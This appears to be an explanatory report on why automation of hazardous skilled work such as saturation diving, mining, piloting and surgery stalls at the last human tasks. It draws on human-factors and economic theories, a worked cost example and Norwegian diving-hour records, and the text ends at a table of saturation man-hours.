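# Why automation of hazardous skilled work stalls at the last tasks

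## The question, the four cases and the terms

Diving, mining, flying and surgery are skilled occupations in which a mistake or a failure can kill someone. Machines now do much of the work in diving, mining and flying, and some of it in surgery, but people still do part of the work in all four. This interests people outside these trades because AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work using tools, software or a robot body) are taking over tasks in other occupations, and it is an open question whether they will also leave some tasks to people.

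One such remaining task was on the seabed off Trinidad and Tobago, in about 450 feet (137 metres) of water. A manifold there, a steel structure that gathers the flow from several gas wells, had flanges, which are flat rims at the ends of pipes that can be bolted together. The flanges were recessed in the manifold's frame, so a diver had to reach past the steelwork to line up the joint and tighten the bolts. On jobs of this kind, a remotely operated vehicle (ROV), a robot on a cable that a pilot steers from the ship, often hovers beside the diver. An ROV could light those bolts but could not reach them. According to *ROV technology facilitates subsea hardware retrofit job* (Puskar and Brister, 2019), there was no standard way to make the connections without divers.

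Under pressure, the gas a diver breathes dissolves into blood and tissue. If the diver comes up too fast, the gas forms bubbles that can cripple or kill. After long enough at one depth, the body absorbs no more gas, so the slow return to surface pressure takes the same time after a month as after a few days. Saturation divers therefore live for weeks in a pressurised chamber on the ship, ride down to work in a diving bell at the same pressure, and decompress once, at the end.

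The definition of saturation diving in IOGP's *Recommended Practices for Diving Operations* (2021), the oil and gas producers' guide, centres on the point about decompression time. Nautilus' *The Divers Who Stretch the Limits of Human Biology* (2025) gives a rule of thumb of one day of decompression for every hundred feet plus one more, or five or six days for the Trinidad manifold. In *Under Pressure*, Cowie, a saturation diver for 17 years, describes stays of up to 28 days, with four teams of three keeping the work going round the clock. Havtil, Norway's offshore regulator, permits only saturation diving below 50 metres (*Manned underwater operations*).

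One diver told Nautilus that the 160 people on the ship above were "all there so you can tighten this one bolt". The ship, the chamber, the gas and the staff who tend them are part of the cost of human presence, which is what an operator must pay while even one person is in the hazard.

### Tasks, jobs and stalls

A task is one distinguishable piece of work, such as tightening the flange. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, uses the International Labour Organization's definition of a job as the tasks and duties that one person performs or is meant to perform. Machines take over individual tasks, so a job disappears only when every task in it has gone to a machine or another person, or is no longer needed. A diver's job includes surveying, cutting and welding as well as bolting.

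A residual task is one that a person still does after machines have taken over most of the job. Some require reaching into an awkward place by hand, and others are hard to specify beforehand. Bill Chilton, the diving manager of the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), explained in Riviera in 2026 that divers who dismantle old offshore installations often work with incomplete drawings or none, on structures that earlier owners altered without recording the changes. Much of what they meet is an exception, an event outside the conditions that a machine's builders planned for.

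A person may still be doing a task that a machine could do. IMCA's *Diver exposed to unplanned release of production gas* (2024) describes two divers at 65 metres who tried to remove a stuck plug with a hammer and a T-bar. Trapped gas, at an estimated pressure of more than 150 bar, shot the plug out and pushed one diver backwards without causing injury. An ROV tool for removing such plugs was available and was specified in the risk assessment, but the supervisor had used divers for this before and did so again. A list of the divers' tasks that day would have included removing the plug, but only because of habit.

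A stall occurs when human work, or human exposure to the hazard, falls as machines arrive and then levels off above zero for years. An occupation that machines never touched has not stalled, and neither has one that is still slowly shrinking. Hours of human work can also stay level while automation continues. If oil companies doubled the equipment on the seabed and divers worked the same hours, the divers' share of the work would have halved.

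### Four ways out of the hazard

Mechanisation gives a worker at the site a more powerful machine. A coal-cutting machine replaces most of a crew of miners using picks, but its driver still works at the coalface. Fewer people face danger for each tonne of coal, and those who remain face the same danger as before or a new one from the machine.

In remote operation a person still does the task but controls the machine from a safe place. ROVs belong in this category, even though they look like robots that work by themselves. IMCA's *Remotely Operated Vehicle Intervention During Diving Operations* (2020) sets a minimum crew of three or four people per twelve-hour shift for one large ROV. That is about as many people as a diving team sends down in the bell, although divers need far more support on deck. Some operators now want to move the pilots ashore. A 2025 study on the website of Havtil, the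 Norwegian regulator, examined that arrangement and recommended gathering the pilots' experience of it. The study left the effects of artificial intelligence and autonomy to future work.

In this report, automation means that a machine does a task without a person controlling it moment by moment. The dynamic positioning system on the diver's ship is an example. It takes readings from satellites and other sensors and drives the thrusters to hold the vessel over the work site. Economists generally use the word more broadly, as Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) do in *Tasks at work*, to cover equipment, robots, software or algorithms taking over tasks that labour used to perform. That definition suits a study of wages, because mechanical and driverless coal cutters both displace miners. It is too broad for hazardous work, where it matters whether the machine still needs an operator and where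 that person sits.

Redesign changes the equipment or the site so that the task disappears or suits a machine. This is how the Trinidad flanges stopped needing a diver. The contractor, Oceaneering, built an adapter that turned a bolted flange into a hub that a single remotely operated clamp could close, and frames that pulled the flexible pipes into line. Its engineers had to work from other companies' drawings and could not check the fit on the real manifold, so they rehearsed for four days in a NASA test pool. In 2018 ROVs connected three wells without a diver. Puskar and Brister both worked for Oceaneering, which has an interest in presenting the method as a model for other fields, but the wells did go into production. Oceaneering had changed the joint rather than built a robot with a diver's reach, and pilots still steered the ROVs throughout.

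When people confuse these four by mistaking remote operation for automation, automation looks nearer than it is. According to World Oil's *Offshore in depth*, ROVs routinely work at 10,000 feet, about ten times as deep as saturation divers go. A crew controls every vehicle, but because no divers work at that depth, someone who counts only people in the water could call the work fully automated. ROVs are good evidence of how far people can withdraw from a hazard, and much weaker evidence of how soon machines will work without human control.

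The opposite mistake is to attribute every remaining diver to the limits of robots. In Midtbø's *Perils of the deep*, a 2013 article for the maritime technology company Kongsberg, the former diver Sverre Gylseth said that a machine could not easily replace a diver's dexterity and ability to process information. That may well have been right about the equipment Gylseth knew, but much of that equipment was designed for divers. *Well-Safe Solutions Installs Saturation Diving System on Well-Safe Guardian Rig* (Offshore Engineer, 2023) reports that the company put the system on a rig for closing old wells so that it could reach wellheads from the 1970s onwards whose designers had planned for divers. Such equipment is an installed base, meaning existing plant whose builders assumed that people would service it. The purchase of the diving system therefore reflects design decisions made decades earlier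 as well as the limits of present robots.

Even ordinary bolted flanges no longer always need a diver. DeepOcean's *Diverless tie-in tools* describes a tool that an ROV carries down to bolt them, and NORWEP's *Flange Tie-in Tool* puts the saving, by the seller's estimate, at €100,000 to €500,000 per connection, mostly from replacing expensive diving vessels. But Maritime Journal's *How automated can commercial diving become?* points out that a large ROV and the ship and machinery around it can cost millions, and that in an emergency divers can start sooner with ordinary tools. Divers therefore still do some jobs because they are cheaper at the time.

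### Who bears the danger

The four occupations also differ in who gets hurt when something goes wrong. In diving and mining it is mainly the worker. IMCA's *Lost time injury (LTI) following stored energy release* (2015) describes a diver who had removed all but four bolts from a flange on a damaged pipe when the joint sprang apart and struck his leg. The wound turned gangrenous, though he recovered fully. Divers also depend on machines that other people look after. In 2012 a ship's positioning system failed in the North Sea, and the drifting ship snapped diver Chris Lemons's hose. The ship took about half an hour to get back to him, and his colleagues found him unconscious and revived him.

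A pilot shares the danger with the passengers, whereas in surgery the patient bears nearly all of it and the surgeon risks little more than infection or a cut.

| Work | Hazard | What machines took over | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diving | Pressure, loss of breathing gas, sudden release of energy from pipes | Work beyond divers' depth; much work on equipment that suits ROVs | Awkward or unforeseen work, often on older equipment |
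| Mining | Rock falls, gas, dust, moving machinery | Cutting, loading and hauling, at some mines without a driver | Maintenance, repair, moving equipment, dealing with bad ground |
| Piloting | A crash, which threatens crew and passengers alike | Holding course, height and speed; some landings | Take-offs, most landings, decisions when something fails, command |
| Surgery | Bleeding, infection or injury to the patient | Steadying and scaling the surgeon's movements; some bone cutting | Most cutting and stitching, choosing what to cut, answering for the result |

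The surgical case fits least well with the others because the surgeon was never in much danger at the operating table. Surgeons steer most surgical robots from a console, so these count as remote operation, but they are meant to make surgery better or easier.

The motive for removing the person changes accordingly. In diving, removing the diver is a gain in itself because it removes the risk of a diver's death. IOGP's guide aims to reduce the risk of diving to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable", and Chilton wants companies to use ROVs and other remote methods wherever they can. Removing divers may also save money. According to Oceaneering, the operator off Trinidad wanted to avoid the high cost of divers in a remote place, and currents kept divers away from the equipment most of the time anyway. Removing an airline pilot protects that pilot, but it protects the passengers only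 if the machine flies at least as well, so the commercial motive weighs more. Removing the surgeon does not remove the hazard, because the patient is the one at risk.

The proof that regulators and customers demand also depends on the danger to people. If an ROV fails to close a joint, it usually causes a delay and a large bill for the ship, but nobody is hurt if the pipe is properly isolated. Engineers can therefore try a tool in a pool for a few days and then take it to sea, as they did for Trinidad. They need stronger evidence when divers are in the water with the ROV, because it can strike, entangle or electrocute them. For this reason, IMCA's guidance gives the diving supervisor authority over the ROV's pilot whenever both are at work. A mine that runs driverless trucks near people on foot has a similar problem.

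Aviation regulators set a harder test, the equivalent level of safety, which requires a new way of working to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that thousands of uneventful flights would provide little evidence that an aircraft with fewer pilots met this test. For a surgical machine, the natural evidence is a trial comparing patients' results, and an accountable person must still approve the outcome, or sign off. People may therefore remain for different reasons in different occupations. Where the machine mainly has to protect the worker and people stay despite strong reasons to remove them, the cause is probably the task, the equipment or the cost. In a cockpit or an operating theatre, the machine might be able to do the work for years before anyone could prove it safe enough.

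### The premise

People often say that experts predicted full automation of these occupations and that it did not happen. Both claims need evidence, and the second also depends on which of the four changes "full automation" means. Off Trinidad, for example, the task no longer involved a diver at all, but no machine did it without human help.

A prediction counts only if we can name who made it, when, and what they expected to happen. Without a date or a deadline, nobody can say that it failed. Statements of purpose do not qualify, such as the business case for replacing diving vessels on NORWEP's page about the flange tool, or Chilton's wish to reduce divers' exposure. Recollections that "everyone thought" the divers would be gone by now are even weaker evidence, because hindsight produces them so easily. Midtbø's 2013 article does contain a dated forecast, but contrary to the familiar account,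 it predicted that companies would need more divers, partly to dismantle old wells.

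## Theories of why some tasks are left to people

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues reported to the US National Research Council on the future of air traffic control. Their report was one of the earliest dated forecasts about machines in hazardous work. They expected that people would still be working hard to guide aircraft many years later. The report also proposed which duties would remain with people, and engineers have argued about this ever since.

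### Dividing the work by strengths

Fitts's team compared people with the machines of the day in eleven statements, which engineers now call the Fitts list. They considered people better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. They considered machines better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that each task in any job should go to whichever of the two does it better.

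The rule divides the work sensibly for the original Trinidad manifold, with the ROV holding the light and the diver tightening the bolts. But it treats the tasks as fixed, and Oceaneering eliminated the need for a diver by changing the joint. De Winter and Dodou (2011) acknowledge in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that the list also ignores cost, safety and the tasks that people and machines do equally well or equally badly.

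The psychologist James Reason argued in 1987 that if someone can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, and if nobody can, it is left to a person's loosely defined flexibility. On this view, the human half of Fitts's list shows what engineers do not yet understand. By 1962 Fitts himself already regarded the list as "trivial and somewhat misleading", and wrote that failure to build a machine as good as a person at some function "simply indicates our ignorance" of psychology.

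De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list as a description of what designers do rather than as advice to them. Designers have mostly given machines the routine work and left people to diagnose, plan and decide. That is a fair description of where the boundary between human and machine work lay at one date, but we cannot use it to predict when the boundary will stop moving. Fitts's team had the same reservation about future machines, and de Winter and Dodou accept that the list applies less well now that computers can generalise from examples.

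In practice, many designers skip the comparison. They automate every task they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which critics call the left-over approach. Two of those critics, Sidney Dekker and David Woods, rejected the idea of dividing tasks between people and machines because they thought it rested on a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over one task in a job without changing the others.

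### What automation does to the person who stays

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) had already described what happens to those other tasks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial control rooms and took some examples from the flight deck.

In this argument, a designer who thinks the operator unreliable tries to eliminate them by automating every task he can specify. The operator keeps "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Nobody chose those tasks to suit a person, and often nobody gave much thought to supporting the person who does them. The operator typically has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

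Taking over from a machine requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may handle the plant like a beginner. The operator also needs to know how the plant behaves, which people learn by controlling it and seeing the results. Finally, the operator needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone who must step in suddenly doesn't have the time. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have had less practice.

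Watching is no easier, as experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster than the operator can and uses more information, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time.

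Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 depended on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation would lack them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point about monitoring, that people without these skills would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely meet a fault. Simulators can supply some of the practice, but not for faults that nobody has thought of. De Winter and Dodou show that the 1951 report already contained much of this. In it, Fitts's team warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in manual control.

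Bainbridge argued that people would stay in automated systems because automating some modes of operation would cost more than the product was worth, or because the public would not accept a high-risk system with no human in it. What a person can usefully do depends on how fast things go wrong. If a plant can shut down simply and cheaply, it should do so automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it. Bainbridge thought that only an automatic response would work for failures that unfold within seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if nobody could make that response reliable enough and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

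The automation of a job can therefore stall while the person kept on for the last tasks steadily loses the skill they were kept for. Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on studies of plant operators and laboratory work on attention, and it does not measure how much skill people lose at a given level of automation. The loss is not inevitable, and the paper suggests remedies such as a period of manual control in every shift.

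### Skills that nobody can write down

Bainbridge assumed that designers cannot work out how to automate some tasks. One explanation comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Such knowledge, called tacit, lets most people recognise a friend's face or ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules they follow.

The labour economist David Autor applied the idea to computers in 2014. A programmer had to write down every step of a task, so computers first took over work whose steps people could state, such as bookkeeping. People kept the work that called for judgment, common sense or flexible movement. Autor called the difficulty of automating tasks whose steps people can't state Polanyi's paradox. A diver who feels a bolt begin to bind, and backs it off before the thread strips, may be using knowledge that is hard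 to put into words.

The main objection to the tacit-knowledge theory is that programmers no longer have to write the rules. A machine-learning system infers them from examples, and it need not do the task the way a person does. Autor discussed this route himself, as well as redesign, which simplifies the surroundings until fixed rules are enough, as the Trinidad clamp did. The objection is strongest where there are many recorded examples. It is weaker for exceptions, because rare events leave few examples, and weaker still for the undocumented offshore structures that Chilton described. Tacit knowledge alone is therefore a weaker barrier to automation than it was when Autor wrote, and it is more likely to leave a task to people when the task is also rare or unrecorded.

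In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that tasks people find easy tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. Chess, for example, is hard for people but easy for machines. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that evolution refined walking, dexterity and vision over millions of years and did nothing comparable for chess or mathematics. If that is right, the last tasks left to people in a skilled trade will often be its least impressive ones, such as reaching, gripping and climbing over rubble.

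Moravec's paradox rests on selected examples and leaves out the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. The evolutionary explanation is also doubtful. Vision is an ancient ability too, yet by 2011 de Winter and Dodou could cite computers that beat people, under certain conditions, at recognising faces and reading lips. Robot hands may lag for more ordinary reasons, such as expensive hardware and a shortage of recorded movements to learn from. If so, they could catch up much faster than the evolutionary explanation suggests.

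Moravec's paradox has different economic implications in hazardous places. Jones and Tonetti use it to support their assumption that firms tend to automate first the tasks on which human labour is expensive. On land, tightening a bolt is easy for people and therefore cheap, so firms have little reason to automate it. At 137 metres underwater, the same task needs a ship, a chamber and a gas supply, which make it expensive. The paradox can explain why a machine struggles with the bolt, but the operator must have some reason other than low wages for accepting the machine's limitations.

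### When one bad task spoils the whole

The theories so far explain a residual task by what machines cannot do. Economists have added a reason why people may keep a task that a machine can do fairly well. It starts from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who took the name O-ring from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In O-ring production the qualities of all the tasks multiply:

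Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here Y is the value of the result as a fraction of the value of a perfect one, and each q is the quality of one task. In the simplest reading, q is the chance that a task succeeds, and Y is the chance that all the tasks do.

Suppose a job has ten tasks and a person does each at a quality of 0.95. The quality of the whole job is the product of the ten, or 0.60, so the job fails four times in ten even though each task is done well. If machines do nine of the tasks at 0.99 and the person still does the tenth at 0.95, the result rises to 0.87. If the person, with only one task to think about, also reaches 0.99, it rises to 0.90.

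That last step raises the standard a machine must beat to take over the last task on quality alone, from 0.95 to 0.99. A machine with a quality of 0.96 would have improved on the person's original work, but it would now lower the result from 0.90 to 0.88.

The person's care also becomes more valuable as the other tasks become more reliable. Raising the tenth task from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.025 to the result when the other nine are at 0.95, and 0.037 when they are at 0.99. Autor made the same point in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, writing that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps gain in value.

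*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) turned this into a model of which tasks a firm automates. As Imas describes the model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks in a job, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the hours spent on it. The firm can rent a machine for any task, and every machine has the same fixed quality and rent. When a machine takes over a task, the worker divides the freed hours among the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

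In the model, a worker with ten tasks and ten hours starts by spending one hour on each task. Rent and wages aside, the first machine can be only 39 per cent as good as the worker without lowering output, because the other nine tasks each get a little more time. The seventh machine has to be slightly better than the worker originally was. The ninth must be two and a half times as good, and the tenth must be ten times as good, because it replaces someone who now spends all ten hours on one task. The tenfold figure is unrealistic, since a person who spends ten hours on a bolt does not tighten it ten times as well. But the required quality would still rise even if extra time helped much less than the model assumes.

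Gans and Goldfarb conclude from the model that automation cannot be judged task by task, because automating one task changes the return from automating the others.

Firms may also have to adopt machines in bundles, even when the machines improve smoothly. In a variation on the first example, a perfect job is worth 1, each machine raises its task from 0.95 to 0.99, and each costs 0.03 to rent. One machine alone adds only 0.025, which is less than its rent, but ten together add 0.306 and cost 0.30. The firm would use no machines at a rent of 0.031 and ten at 0.030. An outsider would see no machines for years and then ten at once, although the rent had barely changed.

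Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the machines make the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. They therefore argue that indices scoring an occupation by adding up its exposed tasks will overstate how many workers machines displace, at least where tasks depend on one another in this way.

Imas describes an incentive that works in the opposite direction. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one task and the worker has nineteen others, it must still pay the worker, but if that task is the last one, the firm saves the whole wage. The last task is therefore where a machine must meet the highest standard and also where automation brings the largest reward. A comment under Imas's essay applies this to office workers, predicting that they will become more and more valuable until they suddenly are not.

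The cost of a failure decides which force is stronger. In the ten-task example, each 0.01 by which the last machine falls short of 0.99 loses about 0.9% of the value of a perfect job. If a perfect job is worth $1 million, a machine at 0.97 loses about $18,000 each time. A firm would accept that if the person cost more than the loss plus the machine's rent. In aviation, the firm is not allowed to make that trade. A regulator who demands an equivalent level of safety holds the machine to the person's standard, whatever the saving.

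The model also assumes that freed time makes people better at what remains, and Bainbridge gives reasons to doubt this. The assumption is reasonable if the person does the last task all day. But someone who only steps in once every few years gets less practice and spends more hours watching. If quality at the last task slips from 0.95 to 0.90, the quality of the ten-task job comes out at 0.82 instead of 0.90. A machine would then need to beat only 0.90 at that task. The theory therefore predicts that the quality a machine must beat rises when a person practises the task constantly and falls when the person mostly waits to do it.

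*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper, models workers who get better at a task by doing related ones. They keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, to stay good at those it cannot. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster of related tasks therefore adds little or nothing to output, while finishing the cluster adds more. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) derives a similarly uneven pattern from the order of tasks. Several models predict sudden adoption for different reasons, which makes the prediction more credible, though all of them assume that tasks depend closely on one another.

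Even if the remaining workers are paid better, there may be few of them. Imas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers still want ten calculators a day, nine of the workers lose their jobs. Demand for underwater connections is probably similar, since cheaper flange bolting would not lead an operator to drill many more wells. Drawing on work by Autor and Neil Thompson, Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effects depend on which tasks the machine takes. If it takes the simple ones, the job requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay can rise. If it takes the expert ones, more people can do the job and pay can fall. Gans thinks the effect on pay is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the worker contributes more but the firm also has a better alternative to employing them.

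Firms may also redesign the job around the tasks that remain. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a worker's pay depends on the most expert task in the job, and a senior job can survive while the junior job that used to include the automated work disappears. Hazardous trades would then have trouble training senior workers, a problem like the one Bainbridge described, because people usually learn senior jobs by working in junior ones.

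### Weak links and substitutes

Jones and Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, apply a related idea to whole industries. Their model concerns how much of each task gets done, whereas Gans and Goldfarb's concerns how well. In its simplest form, if Yᵢ is the amount of task i, total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one task makes up for too little of another. When σ is below 1, the exponent on each Yᵢ is negative, so a task in unlimited supply contributes nothing to the sum. If every task except one becomes unlimited, only that one is left in the sum, and output equals its amount. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

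How much a weak link limits output depends on σ. Suppose ten equally important tasks start at the same level, and machines then supply unlimited amounts of nine while the amount of the tenth stays fixed. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti assume, output can rise to at most about 2.7 times its starting level. The limit is ten times at 0.5 and about 215 times at 0.7, and there is no limit at 1 or above. If all the workers from the nine tasks move to the tenth and do it equally well, each of these limits is ten times as high.

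The argument therefore depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti base their choice of σ on estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. These mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti reason that σ itself should be lower. They also observe that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, although computers had spread everywhere, as one would expect if plentiful computing could not make up for scarcity elsewhere. According to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, even unlimited productivity in today's software tasks would raise US output by only about 2 per cent. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak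 links.

An economy-wide estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is a poor guide to its value at a particular wellhead. In the short run, σ there is close to zero, because more surveying can't make up for an untightened joint. Over ten years it is much higher, because engineers can replace the bolted joint with a clamp. A weak link in today's equipment can therefore disappear when the equipment is redesigned.

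In this model, a machine takes over a task when it produces more per dollar than a worker does. Firms switch when the two costs are equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated nothing new after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth in US private business up to 2023 would not have happened. They dated the automation of each task by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a method they call heroic, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the direction of the effect.

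The weak-links model does not require people to keep any particular task. In one of the scenarios Balsinde describes, some tasks stay human permanently, and the share of income going to the owners of machines eventually falls to zero. In another, machines take over every task and labour's share falls to zero. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn from the data that automated tasks produce. Even when machines eventually do everything, the share of tasks done by people shrinks more and more slowly. If, for illustration, that share halved each time the elapsed time doubled, a share of 10 per cent after ten years would fall to 5 per cent after twenty and 2.5 per cent after forty. Over a few years late in that period, the decline would be very hard to tell from a stall.

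### A worked example: the cost of human presence

None of these models includes the cost of the ship, the chamber and the gas, which an operator must pay whether a diver does one task or twenty. Adding this fixed cost changes their results considerably. The figures in this example are invented.

An offshore site needs twenty tasks a year. A diver's labour costs $0.1 million per task, and the ship and everything else that keeps divers alive cost another $10 million a year if any diver goes down at all. With divers doing everything, the annual bill is $12 million. The table shows the annual bill as machines take over, first if each machine task costs $0.05 million and then if it costs $0.2 million.

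| Tasks done by machine | Annual bill if a machine task costs $0.05m | Annual bill if a machine task costs $0.2m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.00m | $12.00m |
| 10 | $11.50m | $13.00m |
| 19 | $11.05m | $13.90m |
| 20 | $1.00m | $4.00m |

With the cheaper machines, automating nineteen of the twenty tasks saves $0.95 million, or about 8 per cent. Automating the twentieth saves another $10.05 million. In general, if a task costs w when done by a person and m when done by a machine, and having anyone present costs F, automating each task saves w − m, except the last, which saves w − m + F.

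With the more expensive machines, automating only some of the tasks costs more than automating none. An operator who cannot automate the twentieth task should leave all twenty to divers, even though a machine could do the other nineteen, because a diver who is already on the seabed can do one more task for very little. That may be part of the reason companies keep sending divers to do tasks for which a tool exists. An operator who can automate the twentieth should automate all twenty together, which cuts the cost by two-thirds.

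Under this arithmetic, automation either jumps ahead or stalls for a long time. The operator should be willing to pay up to $10.1 million a year for a machine that does the last task, because that is what the last diver costs. If the cheapest machine's annual cost falls from $11 million to $10.2 million over many years, the divers stay throughout, and all of them leave when it reaches $10 million.

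A prize of $10 million a year should attract inventors, so a long stall needs further explanation. The last task is usually last because it is the hardest. A company that solves only that task has little to sell to an operator who still needs a diver for the other nineteen. The machine must also be very reliable. If it fails one time in twenty and a diving ship has to wait nearby in case it does, the operator pays for the machine and most of the cost of the ship.

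The example exaggerates by treating the cost of keeping people on site as indivisible. Companies can hire a diving ship by the day, so if automating nineteen of twenty tasks cuts days at sea by the same proportion, the savings and the decline in diving are both gradual. Sites also reach the turning point in different years, so an industry can shrink smoothly even if each site goes straight from a full diving team to none. Jumps should be clearest where the cost cannot be divided, as with a cockpit, which an aircraft needs whether it has one pilot or two. The mechanism hardly applies to surgery, because the surgeon needs no life support and the patient has to be in the room anyway.

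### What each theory predicts

The theories give different answers about which tasks stay, what those who do them earn, and what ends a stall.

| Theory | Which tasks stay with people | Pay of those who remain | What ends the stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by strengths | Improvisation, judgment, recognising patterns | No prediction | A machine that outperforms people on the task |
| Left-over tasks and lost practice | Whatever designers could not automate, plus watching and taking over | Workers may insist on high pay after the skilled content has gone | Automatic recovery or shutdown that works without the operator |
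| Tacit knowledge | Work whose rules nobody can state and few have recorded | High only if few people have the skill | Learning from enough examples, or simpler surroundings |
| Moravec's paradox | Reaching, gripping, moving over rough ground | Low, unless danger or training makes workers scarce | Cheap and capable robot bodies |
| O-ring production | The task that a focused person does better than a machine | Can rise until a full replacement is credible, then uncertain | A machine that beats the focused person, or a bundle that saves the whole wage |
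| Weak links | Tasks that machines do at a higher cost than people | Rises as the other tasks become plentiful | Machines that become cheaper than people at the last tasks, or a way to do without those tasks |
| Cost of human presence | The hardest task, and easy ones done on the same visit | Can be high, because wages are a small part of the bill | A solution for the last task that costs less than the whole fixed cost |

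Some of these predictions conflict, so records of real work can help to choose between them. If tasks are left to people because machines cannot do them, people should be doing only those tasks, and much the same tasks should remain at old and new sites. If the cost of having people on site determines which tasks they do, people who are already there should also be doing easy work, as the two divers with the hammer and T-bar were, and sites designed to do without divers should need none.

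The theories also differ on how workers' skills change in the years before the last person leaves. In the O-ring model, those who remain should get better at their task and often be better paid. In Bainbridge's account, they should get worse at it, possibly without anyone noticing until the machine returns control to them.

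## Diving: forty years of activity records

Norwegian authorities set up a database of offshore diving in 1985, and the regulator, Havtil, still reports on it every year. The database covers the decades in which ROVs went from carrying cameras to welding pipelines, so it can show whether divers' exposure fell as the machines arrived and where the fall stopped. It records hours and accidents but very little about tasks. The history of one job, cutting into a pipeline while gas flows through it, fills part of that gap.

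### From cameras to most of the inspection

ROVs came to the Norwegian shelf in the late 1970s as aids to divers. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Diving*, Phillips, which ran the Ekofisk oil field in the southern North Sea, was the first company there to use them. Crews called the machines eyeballs because they were little more than cameras with motors. Each of the field's two diving ships carried one to look at the steelwork and watch over the divers.

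Engineers of the 1980s were cautious about remotely operated vehicles (ROVs). Maslin's *UTC*, which draws on papers from the Underwater Technology Conference in Bergen, quotes Svein Mathiassen, a company director, telling the 1982 meeting that ROVs performed "excellently" within their design conditions but were "unable to adapt" outside them. In 1986, two contractors complained that designers had not made subsea equipment and ROVs to fit each other. By 1988, speakers from Sub Sea Dolphin reported that ROVs did most inspection and a growing amount of maintenance and construction, although divers were still the mainstay of maintenance.

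At Ekofisk in 1989, Phillips used an ROV with two manipulator arms, room for five cameras, and attachments for cleaning welds and fitting the anodes that protect steel from corrosion. ROVs did 90 per cent of that year's inspection of structures and pipelines on the field. The water there is only about 70 metres deep, which divers can reach, so depth does not explain the use of ROVs.

Phillips had replaced divers with an ROV for the inspection but still needed them for the rest of the work. Its next project used divers and an ROV together. Engineers fitted the ROV with a platform on each side for divers to stand on and a frame underneath with pumps and hydraulic connections for their tools.

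### The hours

The database measures exposure in man-hours in saturation, which include every hour a diver lives under pressure, day and night. Scandpower's *Analysis of Risk in Manned Underwater Operations* (2005), a consultancy's study for the oil companies Statoil, Norsk Hydro and Esso, reports that two divers in each team of three work in the water, for up to six hours a day. Four teams cover a day, so twelve divers log 288 hours in saturation for at most 48 hours of work in the water, or one hour in six. On deep jobs the proportion is nearer one in nine, because after fourteen days of work at 150 metres a diver needs another seven or eight days to decompress.

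Havtil's annual report on its diving database, *Rapport fra Havindustritilsynets dykkedatabase DSYS*, gives 53,396 hours for 2025. By the same arithmetic, that is 6,000 to 9,000 hours of work on the seabed, or a year's work for three to five full-time employees.

The table gives the turning points. The figures up to 2003 come from Scandpower, and the later ones come from Havtil, which was called Ptil until a few years ago.

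| Year or period | Man-hours in saturation |
|---|---|
| 1975 (estimate) | 70,900 |
| 1984 | 386,136 |
| 1985–1993, yearly average | about 182,000 |
| 1994 | 88,303 |
| 1996 | 28,670 |
| 1997 | 101,606 |
| 2002 | 12,426 |
| 2014 | 134,433 |
| 2017 | 15,568 |
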